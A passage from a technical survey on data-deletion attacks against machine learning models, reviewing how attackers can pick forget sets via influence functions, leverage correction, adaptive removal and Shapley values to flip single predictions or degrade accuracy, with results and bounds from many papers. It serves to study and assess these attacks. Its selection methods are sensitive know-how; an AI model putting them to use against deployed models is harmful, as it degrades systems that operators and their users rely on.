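The mistake is in the curvature. The last point contributes 16 of the 19 units, and once it has gone, only 3 remain. The influence formula still divides by 19. A point's share of the curvature is its leverage, here $h = 16/19$, and dividing the predicted shift by $1-h$ corrects the error:

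$$\frac{96/19^2}{1 - 16/19} = \frac{32}{19} \approx 1.68, \qquad -\frac{13}{19} + \frac{32}{19} = 1.$$

For linear regression with several inputs, $h_i = x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$, where $x_i$ holds the inputs of point $i$ and $X$ has one such row per training point. Dividing by $1-h_i$ gives the exact effect of deleting point $i$ alone.

The uncorrected formula is the same as the second-order unlearning update described earlier. An operator who used that update here would get a model with a slope of $-0.42$, which keeps most of the deleted point's influence. The attacker's ranking would be accurate for this operator, but not for one who retrains.

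The error can also put the wrong point at the top of the ranking. Huang and colleagues placed 1,000 points around a line with slope $-1$ and added one at $(10^6, 10^6)$. The fitted slope was close to 1 with the outlier and close to $-1$ without it. The influence ranking still put one of the other 1,000 points first, because the outlier had pulled the line so close to itself that its residual, and therefore its gradient, was almost zero. The leverage-corrected score ranked the outlier first.

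Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, extend the correction to other models. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability $p_i$ of one of two labels, the leverage becomes $h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$. They tested it on five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training points. Ordinary influence usually underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled scores came close to the effect measured by refitting. The difference was large when the model had at least about as many parameters as data points, and small under strong regularisation. Ordinary influence may therefore also underestimate the effect in neural networks, which often have far more parameters than data points, but these tests only trained logistic regression on fixed features.

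### When single-point scores miss a group

Correct scores for single points can still lead to a poor forget set. Suppose a classifier gives each input the label of its closest training point, and the target is at 0 on a line, with cats at $-1$ and $1$ and a dog at 2. Deleting either cat changes nothing, because the other is still closest, but deleting both changes the prediction to "dog". Each cat has a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant point far away, so a ranking by score does not favour them. Greedy removal with retraining has the same problem at its first step. Nearest-neighbour deletion removes both cats immediately, while genetic search succeeds only once both are in the same candidate set.

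The regression example shows a milder form of this. Deleting one copy of $(1, 1)$ lowers the slope by 0.094. Deleting all three lowers it by 0.316, more than three times as much, because each remaining copy gains leverage as the others disappear. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. For $c$ identical points with leverage $h$ each,

$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all } c}{\text{effect of deleting one}} = \frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

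With $c = 3$ and $h = 1/19$, the ratio is 3.375, and it grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1. Conversely, two points may each help the attacker when deleted alone, yet deleting both may help less than deleting only the better one, because the first deletion moves the model so far that the second moves it back. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation and prove that either effect can make leverage-corrected scores fail.

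Huang and colleagues found such failures in realistic data. In one simulation, 1,000 points followed a downward trend and a separate cluster of ten lay far away. The overall slope was 0.52, and without the cluster it was $-0.99$. Both the influence ranking and the leverage-corrected ranking picked some points from the cluster and some from the main group, and the slope stayed positive. The ten points had masked each other, because removing one barely changed the slope while most of the cluster remained. In a dataset on gene activity in mouse brains, deleting 172 of 65,539 points reversed an association between two genes, but neither ranking reversed it even with a budget of 656 points.

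The usual fix is to delete one point, refit the model and recalculate all the scores before choosing the next. Hu and colleagues compared this adaptive method with one-off rankings on linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network for MNIST. The adaptive method found sets that were more influential on average at every budget they tried. They also prove that it finds the best pair in certain cases of cancellation, provided the most influential single point belongs to that pair. If it doesn't, the first deletion is wrong and the method can't undo it.

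Huang and colleagues are more optimistic. Adaptive removal with exact single-point effects was the only method that passed all their tests, and they could make it fail only with artificially constructed data. Hu and colleagues look for the single most influential set, while Huang and colleagues accept any small set that reverses the conclusion. An attacker's aim is usually closer to the second, since any forget set within the budget that achieves the goal will do. But Huang and colleagues studied only linear regression, where refitting takes little compute. On 75,000 simulated points with 50 coefficients, the influence ranking took 0.03 seconds and adaptive removal took about 75 seconds. For a large neural network, refitting after every deletion may take more compute than the attack is worth.

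Two papers from 2026 try to account for groups without refitting. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the curvature of the target loss. Write $u_S = \sum_{z \in S} H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z;\theta^*)$ for the total predicted shift and $H_{\text{adv}}$ for the Hessian of the attacker's loss. The estimated change is then

$$\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)^{\top} u_S + \tfrac12\, u_S^{\top} H_{\text{adv}}\, u_S.$$

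The second term contains a contribution from every pair of points, typically positive if the two deletions move the model in similar directions. Deleting a cluster of similar, useful points therefore raises ordinary test loss by more than the sum of their separate scores. On each of six combinations of dataset and model, the new estimate ranked the effects of group deletions better than ordinary influence did, improving the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67. The groups consisted of similar points, whose combined effect is hard to estimate by summing scores. But the method still simply adds the parameter shifts, so it doesn't correct for leverage or masking inside $u_S$.

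Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *Groups Don't Move as One* that the predicted effects of deleting a group of points can sum to nearly zero either because every effect is weak or because strong effects cancel out. They divide the group into clusters with similar predicted effects and adjust each cluster's weight, which gives better predictions than the plain sum. Their evidence is less direct because they tested random groups and compared their predictions with a mathematical stand-in for retraining.

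### Influence in deep networks

For deep networks, even the scores of single points have been unreliable, partly because of the same flat directions that disrupt the second-order update. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the formula by differentiating through training itself. It works backwards from the final model through every training step, calculates how the weight of each point in that step's batch affected the final result, and adds up these contributions. The sum is the exact derivative for that training run.

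When random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were removed, the method's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses of retrained models, against 0.25 for the older methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. The calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model and must be repeated for each quantity of interest, but an attacker with a single loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ needs to run it only once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that this one run gives predictions for every possible forget set, and it develops a compressed version for many targets.

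This makes influence ranking look much more practical for neural networks, but random deletions are an easier test of the method than an attack would be. Many of the effects cancel out in a random set, whereas an attacker picks points whose effects all go in the same direction, which moves the model further from where the derivative was exact. Even with random deletions, Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions became less accurate when they removed 20% of the data. Hu and colleagues also warn that scores can correlate well with the true effects overall and still be wrong for the most extreme points, which are the ones an attacker wants. The method also still adds up scores across points, so it can't detect a pair like the two cats.

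The method also requires the attacker to have the training data, the order of the batches and the model's state throughout training, not just the final parameters. Training has to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. Many standard training procedures don't, but small modifications often fix this. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise finds that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe.

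Finally, the prediction applies to one starting point and one order of the data. An operator who retrains will normally use new ones, so the attacker would have to average the scores over several training runs. Checking these averages takes many training runs when the effects are small. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs across 50 random seeds to measure the effects of deleting 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of GPT2-small, a small language model.

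## Making one prediction, class or subpopulation fail

The narrowest deletion attacks aim at a single input. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives the input any wrong label, such as "dog" or "frog" for a photograph of a cat. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. With two possible labels the two attacks are the same, but with more labels a targeted attack is harder. Wider attacks try to lower accuracy on a whole class, such as all cats, or on a subpopulation, such as black cats photographed indoors. An attacker who can get one cat photograph misclassified can't necessarily do this, because the predictions for other cats may depend on different training points.

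### Why narrow targets need few deletions

A model's prediction on an unusual input often depends on a handful of similar training points. An attacker who wants to make that one prediction wrong only has to delete those points. Lowering average accuracy takes more deletions, because the attacker has to do the same for many inputs, and most of them depend on different points.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured how much single training images affect predictions on single test images. They used CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, and trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of those images. They then compared how often networks trained with and without each training image classified each test image correctly. In 1,015 pairs, a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class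 by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training image.

Feldman and Zhang then retrained without the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the data. Over 100 runs, accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% on the whole test set and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 test images in the pairs. Those 888 images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Lowering average accuracy takes many deletions, even when the deleted images are unusually influential. Here, up to 1,015 deletions caused about 254 extra errors in 10,000 predictions, or as many as four deletions per error.

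Not every input is this fragile. Feldman and Zhang picked the 888 images because they were easy to affect, and the strongest effects, above 40 points, nearly always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. On MNIST, the same search found only 33 such test images, probably because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. An attacker who needs only some error can pick fragile targets the same way, but one who needs a particular input to fail must overcome however many training examples support its correct prediction.

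*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean points to get a certain input right, a model trained on $N$ points can tolerate at most about $N/n$ poisoned points on that input, up to a constant factor. With 50,000 training points, an input that takes 50 examples to learn could withstand about 1,000 poisoned points, while one that takes 5,000 could withstand only about ten. The conjecture is about ideal learners, but it likewise implies that some inputs take far fewer poisoned points to attack than others.

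### How few removals change an answer

*Datamodels* (2022) estimates how many training images need to be removed to make networks misclassify a given CIFAR-10 test image. It trains many networks on random parts of the training set. For each test image, it then fits a linear formula that uses the presence or absence of each training image to predict how strongly a network will favour the right label. The training images with the largest weights in this formula are the best candidates for removal. It retrains networks without the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, finds the number at which they start to get the test image wrong on average, and adds 20% to be safe.

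Among 300 random test images, a fifth needed fewer than 40 removals to be misclassified, or 0.08% of the training set. Over a quarter needed fewer than 100, and about half needed 250 or fewer, which is 0.5% (the paper gives 0.4%). For over 90% of the 300 images, networks retrained without the chosen examples did misclassify the image on average. The counts are therefore mostly upper limits, and a better search might find smaller sets. The attacks were untargeted, so forcing a specific wrong label could take more removals.

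The attacker's search method makes a large difference. *Datamodels* tried older methods, including influence scores and distance in a pretrained network's representation, which is the idea behind nearest-neighbour deletion. The best of them needed over 600 removals per image to make a fifth of the test images fail, compared with 40 for the paper's own method. The linear formulas were also accurate on sets picked for their effect, which are a harder test than random ones. For sets of 10 to 1,280 images chosen by five rules, predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.98. Fitting the formulas required as many as 300,000 trained networks, but the later method of Ilyas and Engstrom would greatly reduce the computation needed for such a search.

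Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, asked the same question about text. They trained logistic regression on five two-label tasks, using either word counts or numerical representations from the language model BERT. Their method adds up the estimated effects of removing training points until the prediction should change, then searches that set for a smaller one. They checked each set by retraining without it.

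| Task | Training texts | Average removals (word counts / BERT) | Test predictions that flipped after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 151 / 303 | 78% / 72% |
| Essay grading | 11,678 | 134 / 135 | 11% / 8% |
| Emotion | 9,025 | 345 / 327 | 91% / 71% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 415 / 239 | 60% / 44% |
| Tweet sentiment | 18,000 | 177 / 569 | 91% / 68% |

The average removals amount to roughly 1% to 4% of the training texts. These averages cover only the cases where the method found a set to remove, so they leave out the most resistant predictions. For about nine in ten essays it found none, even after going through the entire training set. The estimates could also be wrong. On tweets with BERT, the method found a set for 90% of the test texts, but about a quarter of those predictions didn't flip after retraining.

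Some predictions flipped after a single deletion. The model misclassified a positive film review that mentioned sex and drugs as negative because of one negative training review that mentioned them too. Deleting that training review corrected the prediction. Yang and colleagues count flips in both directions because they want to help people contest automated decisions. An attacker needs to make correct predictions wrong, which may take more deletions if the model's mistakes tend to lie closer to the decision boundary than its correct predictions do.

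They also found that confident predictions generally took more removals to change, but there were many exceptions, so an operator can't rely on the model's confidence to tell which predictions are fragile.

### Success rates when the model trains without the points

Barash and colleagues tested the attack within their square-root budget. For MNIST, they trained on 400 images, 200 for each of two digits, then picked a test image that the model classified correctly and removed 20 training images. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of attack and model. The synthetic data had 400 points scattered around two centres. IMDB has 50,000 film reviews, so its budget was at most 223 removals.

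The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The white-box results are for genetic search, and the black-box results are for nearest-neighbour deletion unless marked otherwise.

| Data | Model under attack | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two digits | Small neural network | 100 | 45 (genetic search: 27) |
| MNIST, two digits | Naive Bayes | 100 | 80 |
| MNIST, two digits | Support vector machine | 82 | 15 (genetic search) |
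| Synthetic | Decision tree | 85 | 90 |
| Synthetic | Small neural network | 88 | 65 |
| Synthetic | Support vector machine | 87 | 48 |
| Synthetic | Naive Bayes | 58 | 17 |
| IMDB | Convolutional network | 80 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | – | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | – | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | – | 25 |

Barash and colleagues report that white-box attacks typically succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, with the main exception being naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, on the synthetic data. Most of these results come from very small models and datasets. The neural network for MNIST had two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and 20 deletions were 5% of its training data. When the attacker's substitute model had 8 neurons per layer instead of 16, the success rate of genetic search fell from 100% to 27%.

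The CIFAR-10 results come from larger networks, but from only 250 training images per class, a twentieth of the usual number. Their success rates were among the lowest, even though predictions should have little local support with so little data. One possible reason is that the networks were pretrained. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random samples. Only 38 training images showed clear signs of memorisation, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. If a network's internal representation does not change, removing a few images may have little effect on its predictions.

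The tables compare the attacks with one another but not with random deletions, so they don't show how often random deletions would have changed a borderline answer. Barash and colleagues also count an attack as successful whenever the model misclassifies the target, although the attacker's stated goal is one chosen label. This makes no difference with two labels, but on CIFAR-10, which has ten, it could make the targeted attack look more successful than it was.

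### What the theorem proves

Barash and colleagues report negligible changes in overall accuracy throughout, and their theorem helps to explain this. In the earlier example, the attacker wants the model to label a photograph of a cat "dog". The inputs within some distance of that photograph form its neighbourhood. Let $q_{\text{dog}}$ be the share of all data that are dogs in this neighbourhood, and $q_{\text{cat}}$ the share that are cats in it. In the theorem, the attacker removes every nearby cat and raises the nearby dogs' share by $q_{\text{cat}}$. The learner then trains on the altered data and, with high probability, reaches an error below some small $e$.

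Nearby dogs count for at least as much in the altered data as in the original, so the learner can mislabel less than a share $e$ of them. Two results follow:

$$\text{share of inputs in the neighbourhood labelled "dog"} \;\ge\; q_{\text{dog}} - e,$$

$$\text{error on the original data} \;\le\; e + q_{\text{cat}}.$$

The second inequality limits the side effects. If the nearby cats are 1% of the data, removing them adds at most one percentage point to the bound on the model's error, an increase that an operator could easily miss.

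The first inequality is much weaker than it looks because it only requires the label "dog" for the real dogs nearby, and a learner with error below $e$ on the untouched data would also satisfy it. The proof doesn't determine what the learner does with the cats it no longer sees. It may label them "dog" because only dogs remain around them, or it may still label them correctly using what it learned from cats elsewhere.

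The size of the training set decides whether the budget covers the deletions that the theorem assumes. Removing all nearby cats from $n$ training points takes $q_{\text{cat}}\,n$ deletions, while the budget is $\sqrt{n}$. The budget is large enough only if

$$n \le \frac{1}{q_{\text{cat}}^2}.$$

If the nearby cats are 1% of the data, the attacker can make enough deletions only when there are at most 10,000 training points. With a million points, the attack would need 10,000 deletions, but the attacker could make only 1,000. The evidence that the attack works under a fixed budget therefore comes from the experiments.

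### Success rates after an unlearning request

Zhao and colleagues tested targeted attacks against five unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and Diabetes, a set of 70,692 health survey responses with 21 numerical features. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with random forget sets and with forget sets chosen by the relaxation method described earlier.

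| Unlearning method | Diabetes, random | Diabetes, chosen | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 4 | 100 | 8 | 80 |
| Second-order | 6 | 100 | 10 | 82 |
| Unrolling SGD | 4 | 100 | 6 | 78 |
| Amnesiac | 8 | 98 | 4 | 74 |
| SISA | 47 | 74 | 13 | 67 |

The SISA results matter most because SISA is the only exact method in the table. For the other four methods, the low scores for random deletion show that the choice of points matters, but the harm could come from the missing data or from the parameter update.

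On CIFAR-10, chosen deletions succeeded 67% of the time under SISA, 54 percentage points more often than random ones. On Diabetes, the advantage was only 27 points, because random deletions succeeded 47% of the time. Zhao and colleagues give margins of 7 and 12 points for the two Diabetes success rates. If these are standard errors, as in the paper's graphs, the advantage is only about twice its standard error.

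Random deletions succeeded at most 8% of the time under the other methods, but their success rate was high under SISA on Diabetes. SISA retrains part of the system, and the randomness in that retraining could explain the difference by changing borderline predictions. Retraining the same shards without deleting anything would show how many predictions change for this reason alone.

Zhao and colleagues describe their static attacks as requests to delete whole data points, so these appear to be true deletion attacks. But they don't report in the main paper how many points the attacks in the table removed, so the success rates can't be used to work out how many deletions each wrong answer took.

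The number of SISA shards also affects how many deletions an attacker needs. Levine and Feizi (2020) studied a similar system in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. A fixed rule assigns each training point to one shard, and the shards' models vote. Deleting a point changes only one shard, so it can change at most one vote. The same argument applies to SISA when its models decide by majority vote. Suppose 30 of 50 models vote "cat" and 12 vote "dog". Each vote that switches from "cat" to "dog" narrows the gap by two, so nine deletions can at most produce a tie.

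With 50 shards on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the test images would still be classified correctly after any nine deletions or insertions. With 3,000 shards on MNIST, the guarantee covered 509 changes. Sharding lowers accuracy because each model learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 70.16% with 50 shards and 55.65% with 250. Using 250 shards also reduced the guarantee to five changes, since the weaker models agreed less often. The guarantee can never exceed half the number of shards, so a SISA system with five shards could be guaranteed to withstand two deletions at most, though in practice it might withstand many more.

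### Attacks on an unfamiliar model

Zhao and colleagues also chose forget sets on one network and used them against another. In these untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, forget sets chosen on ResNet-18 succeeded 86% of the time against VGG-16 and 75% against MobileNetV2. Across all six pairings of different networks, success ranged from 68% to 100%. In targeted attacks on the Diabetes dataset, forget sets chosen for one unlearning method succeeded at least 88% of the time against another.

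The tests of transfer between unlearning methods covered only the first-order update, the second-order update and unrolling SGD, not SISA or full retraining. The three tested methods all add the deleted points' gradients back to the parameters, so it isn't surprising that a forget set that works against one also works against the others.

Barash and colleagues, who trained their models without the chosen points, had far lower black-box success rates. They succeeded 15% of the time against MobileNetV2, compared with 68% and 75% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and 25% of the time against ResNet-18, compared with 98% and 100%. The two papers also differ in their aims, selection methods and amounts of training data, so the gap can't be due only to how the operator removes the points. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that forget sets transfer equally well when the operator retrains.

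### Weakening a class

To study classes with little data, Zhao and colleagues removed points only from the class under attack, taking out 1% to 5% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 5% to 25% on Diabetes. The attack became more successful as they removed more data. Removing chosen points worked much better than removing random points from the same class, which had little effect.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, so these budgets of 1% to 5% of the whole training set are 500 to 2,500 images, or 10% to 50% of the class. The experiment measures how often attacks on chosen inputs succeed, but doesn't report accuracy on the rest of the class. It therefore shows that removing part of a class helps an attacker succeed on chosen inputs, but not that the class as a whole becomes unreliable. It used only the first-order and second-order updates, so it's unclear how much of the harm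 would remain after retraining.

Another experiment tested whether having similar points in the training data makes deletion attacks harder. Zhao and colleagues divided each class into clusters of similar points and trained on either 10% or 50% of each cluster. They then removed the same number of points from every cluster, up to ten. The attacks succeeded more often when the clusters were small, and deleting chosen points again worked better than deleting random ones. This fits the idea of local support, since ten deletions remove a larger share of a small cluster. But the model trained on the small clusters also had only a fifth as much data, which probably made it weaker everywhere. A cleaner test would keep the total amount of data the same and vary only the number of near-copies.

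### Weakening a subpopulation

Zhao and colleagues report that their attacks also work on subpopulations. They started with a test input they had already attacked successfully and found the group of inputs most similar to it in the network's final representation layer. They applied the same deletions and counted how many of the group's predictions failed. In groups of 50, the targeted attack succeeded on every member in the Diabetes dataset and 85% of members in CIFAR-10.

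The result is evidence that a successful attack spreads to similar inputs, but it doesn't measure how vulnerable a subpopulation is if the attacker has to choose it in advance. The experiment used only groups built around inputs on which the attack had already worked, and inputs that the network represents in nearly the same way usually get the same label.

Zhao and colleagues found that the attack also worked well on random groups of test inputs, though less well than on groups of similar inputs. This raises another doubt, because if removing local support were the main cause, unrelated inputs should mostly keep their labels, as they did when Feldman and Zhang retrained. Both unlearning methods, unrolling SGD on Diabetes and amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10, are approximate, so the update may have pushed the whole model towards the attacker's label. If a large share of random CIFAR-10 images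 from all ten classes received that one label, overall accuracy must have dropped sharply, and an operator would notice.

A fair test would define the subpopulations before choosing any deletions, for example by shared attributes or by clusters in a separate network's representation. The attacker would have the same limit on deletions for each group, and the operator would retrain the model. The results would include groups where the attack failed, and compare accuracy inside each group with accuracy elsewhere.

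Feldman and Zhang's experiment comes closer to this, although its groups are tiny. In most of their pairs, a training image and a test image look alike, so each pair is like a subpopulation with a single training example. After full retraining without those training images, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the paired test images, while the rest of the test set accounted for only 0.16 points of the overall drop in accuracy. They too identified the groups by their vulnerability. Deletion can therefore damage some small subpopulations and leave the rest of the model almost untouched, but a subpopulation that an attacker wants to target may be supported by far more training examples.

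## How far a small number of requests can lower overall accuracy

In one of Jasiorski and colleagues' tests, 25 deletions were enough to ruin a digit classifier, but the unlearning procedure did nearly all of that damage. What remains open is whether a small budget could also ruin the overall accuracy of a model that the operator retrains. The argument that it could rests on three claims:

1. A few training points carry much of what the model knows.
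2. An attacker can find those points.
3. The retained data can't replace them.

The attack needs all three to be true of the same points.

### How much a few points carry

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, trained networks on one image per class. On MNIST, ten ordinary images gave an accuracy of about 49%, while ten condensed images, which an optimiser had built to summarise many real ones, gave about 86%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 13% and 28%. A model can therefore learn most of an easy task from a handful of images. But these figures measure accuracy after training on those images alone, whereas an attacker needs to know how much accuracy the model loses when a few images are deleted and tens of thousands remain.

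Cianfarani and Cohen's idealised learner gives a rough idea of how far a few requests can lower accuracy. It has to guess on a group only once all of that group's training points are deleted, so finding the worst forget set is a knapsack problem. Each group's weight is its number of training points and its value is its share of the population. The attacker chooses the groups with the highest total value whose total weight is at most $k$.

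Suppose each group's share of the training data equals its share of the population. Erasing groups that contain $k$ of the $N$ training points then affects a share $k/N$ of inputs. With two labels, half the guesses on those inputs are right by chance, so the error rises by at most $k/(2N)$. With ten labels, it rises by at most $0.9k/N$. Deleting 1% of the data therefore lowers accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points with two labels and 0.9 with ten.

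The attacker can do more damage with fewer requests if the training data under-represent a group. If a group makes up 1% of inputs but only 0.1% of training points, deleting that 0.1% lowers accuracy as much as deleting 1% would if the group were represented proportionally. In this simplified model, a few deletions have a large effect only where the operator collected too little data. Real networks also learn across groups, which could make the loss of accuracy smaller or larger.

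### Finding the most useful points

A common measure of a training point's usefulness is its Shapley value. Let $h(S)$ be the test accuracy of a model trained on the set $S$. The Shapley value of point $j$ among $n$ points is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{h(S \cup \{j\}) - h(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

A training point's Shapley value is the accuracy gained by adding the point to a smaller training set, averaged over all possible sets, with each set size weighted equally. Calculating it exactly would take far too many training runs, so Cianfarani and Cohen replaced the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier that works on the network's internal representation. Shapley values are easy to compute for this kind of classifier.

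Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, show how such values behave when data form clusters. In their example, a cluster adds $u$ to accuracy as long as any of its training points remains. The Shapley value divides $u$ equally among the cluster's points, so each point in a cluster of three is worth $u/3$ and a point on its own is worth $u$. If each cluster makes up the same share of the training data as of the test data, every point has the same value, so ranking points by value doesn't help an attacker.

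The values also change as deletions proceed. After one deletion from a cluster of three, the other two points are worth $u/2$ each, and after a second deletion the last point is worth $u$. An attacker who recalculates the values after each deletion will therefore tend to delete the rest of a cluster, while one who keeps the original ranking may leave single points behind in many clusters and gain little.

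This probably explains a result from Cianfarani and Cohen's experiments. They trained ResNet-18 on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000 and retrained from scratch after each batch. Accuracy fell from about 88% to 83.2% with random deletions, 81.6% with a Shapley ranking calculated once, and 62.7% with recalculated rankings.

The gap of 19 points between the two rankings does not contradict the paper's theorem that a requester who sees the full training set gains nothing from watching the operator's updates. The theorem is about the best possible forget set, and the one-off ranking produces a set that is far from the best. An attacker with the data could run the whole sequence of deletions and recalculations privately, then submit all the requests at once.

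The harm an attacker can do depends heavily on access to the training data. When Cianfarani and Cohen calculated each point's value from a separate sample of CIFAR-10, deleting the points chosen this way did less harm than deleting random points. They attribute this to a noisy estimate and expect that a better one could do more harm than random deletion in some settings.

Other rankings can fail too, and some even help the operator. When Brajovic and colleagues removed the points with the highest memorisation scores first, accuracy rose before it eventually collapsed. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, saw something similar after deliberately mislabelling some training images. Two popular scores tended to rank these images as the most important, so deleting the highest-ranked images first improved the model.

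The results in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) are more favorable to an attacker. The paper studies a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Removing the 30% of examples that one ranking rated most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while using another ranking reduced it to about 56%. The two rankings agreed on the most helpful examples hardly more often than chance. Human preferences are often inconsistent, so removing the examples that support a pattern may leave mostly examples that contradict it. If so, the remaining examples would mislead the model, adding to the harm from losing useful ones.

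An attacker also has to decide how many points to delete before choosing them. Suppose deleting one point causes errors on 1% of test inputs, and deleting a certain pair of other points causes errors on 3%, but deleting only one of the pair has no effect. The best single deletion is the first point, but the best two deletions are the pair, which doesn't include it. Brajovic and colleagues found the same problem in data pruning, where the best set of points to keep may not contain the best smaller set.

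### What the retained data can replace

Data pruning means shrinking a training set without weakening the model. Freese and Theunissen scored each training image by how often a network misclassified it after previously getting it right, or by how wrong the network still was about it early in training. They then removed the easiest images first and retrained. They could remove about 40% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of MNIST with negligible loss of accuracy. At those levels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about two percentage points higher than with random removal, and the difference on MNIST was smaller.

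Pruning removes the points that matter least, while an attacker picks the ones that matter most, so these figures don't set an upper limit on the damage from a chosen forget set. They do show how many deletions could have little effect if an attacker chose badly, and that a point is redundant only while others like it remain. When Freese and Theunissen removed nearly all the training images, models trained on the supposedly most important images did worse than models trained on a random sample of the same size, because the easy images had become necessary once so few were left.

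In a large text collection, the remaining documents can replace deleted material in less obvious ways. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) retrained a language model after removing every document annotated as supporting one of 50 facts. Accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 percentage points compared with a model retrained on everything. Removing the documents found by keyword search, which included 76% of the annotated ones, lowered accuracy by 15 points.

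Rankings based on the model's gradients did more damage than either, so the documents that state a fact aren't necessarily the ones the model depends on most. With these rankings, accuracy on other facts of the same kind fell by 8 to 15 points, about a third of the drop on the 50 targets, while accuracy on other kinds of facts was unaffected.

### Accuracy after removing the most useful points

Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, removed the training images that seven influence methods ranked highest and retrained a small network, ResNet-9. The network had 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 78.83% accuracy before any deletion. *Eigen-Value* (2025) removed the highest-value images and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, after random removal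 and after removal by the most damaging ranking in each test.

| Source | Share removed | Random removal | Most damaging ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri | 5% | 79.14 | 76.09 |
| Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri | 15% | 76.68 | 71.33 |
| Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri | 25% | 75.66 | 67.97 |
| Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri | 35% | 74.06 | 62.30 |
| Cianfarani and Cohen | 36% | 83.2 | 62.7 |
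| *Eigen-Value* | 10% | 50.1 | 46.9 |
| *Eigen-Value*, ResNet-18 features | 50% | 48.7 | 33.6 |

Choosing which points to delete clearly matters, but accuracy falls gradually. In Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri's test, it fell by 2.7 points with 5% of the data removed and by 16.5 points with 35% removed, or about half a point for each 1%. With the recalculated Shapley values, it fell by about 0.7 points for each 1%. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential CIFAR-100 images, it fell by at least 1.3 points for each 1%. These rates are all close to the estimate from the idealised learner, though they come from different models and datasets. None of them suggests that deleting 1% of the data would ruin a model after retraining.

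Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri tested on only 256 images, so each image counts for 0.39 percentage points, and taking the lowest of seven results makes the attack look stronger. But a better search might find much more harmful sets of deletions. *Datamodels* needed far fewer deletions than older methods to change a single prediction, and a similar improvement could be possible for overall accuracy.

Deletions barely changed fine-tuned language models. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, on 2,000 texts and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity was 25.23 with all the texts, 26.49 after randomly removing 40% and 26.80 after removing the 40% ranked most influential. For a model five times as large, fine-tuned on 10,700 texts, removing 40% raised perplexity from 2.54 to 2.58. Both models kept what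 they had learned before fine-tuning, so these results are weak evidence about deletions from the original training data.

### A limit on how far the parameters can move

For some models there is a proof that a small forget set can't move the parameters far. Zhao and colleagues state it for losses that meet two conditions. The loss on each point must be $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance that the parameters move. It must also be $M$-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature $M$. If $\theta^*$ minimises the loss on all $N$ points and $\theta_r$ minimises it after any $k$ deletions, then

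$$\|\theta^* - \theta_r\| \;\le\; \frac{2Lk}{MN}.$$

The proof is short. Let $F$ be the average loss on all $N$ points, and $d$ the distance between the two minima. Strong convexity means that $F$ is higher at $\theta_r$ than at $\theta^*$ by at least $\tfrac{M}{2}d^2$. The retained points can't contribute to this increase, because $\theta_r$ is the best possible setting for them. The $k$ deleted points contribute at most $Ld$ each, or $kLd/N$ on average over the dataset. Therefore

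$$\frac{M}{2}d^2 \;\le\; \frac{kLd}{N},$$

and dividing by $Md/2$ gives the bound. It holds for any choice of points, however clever.

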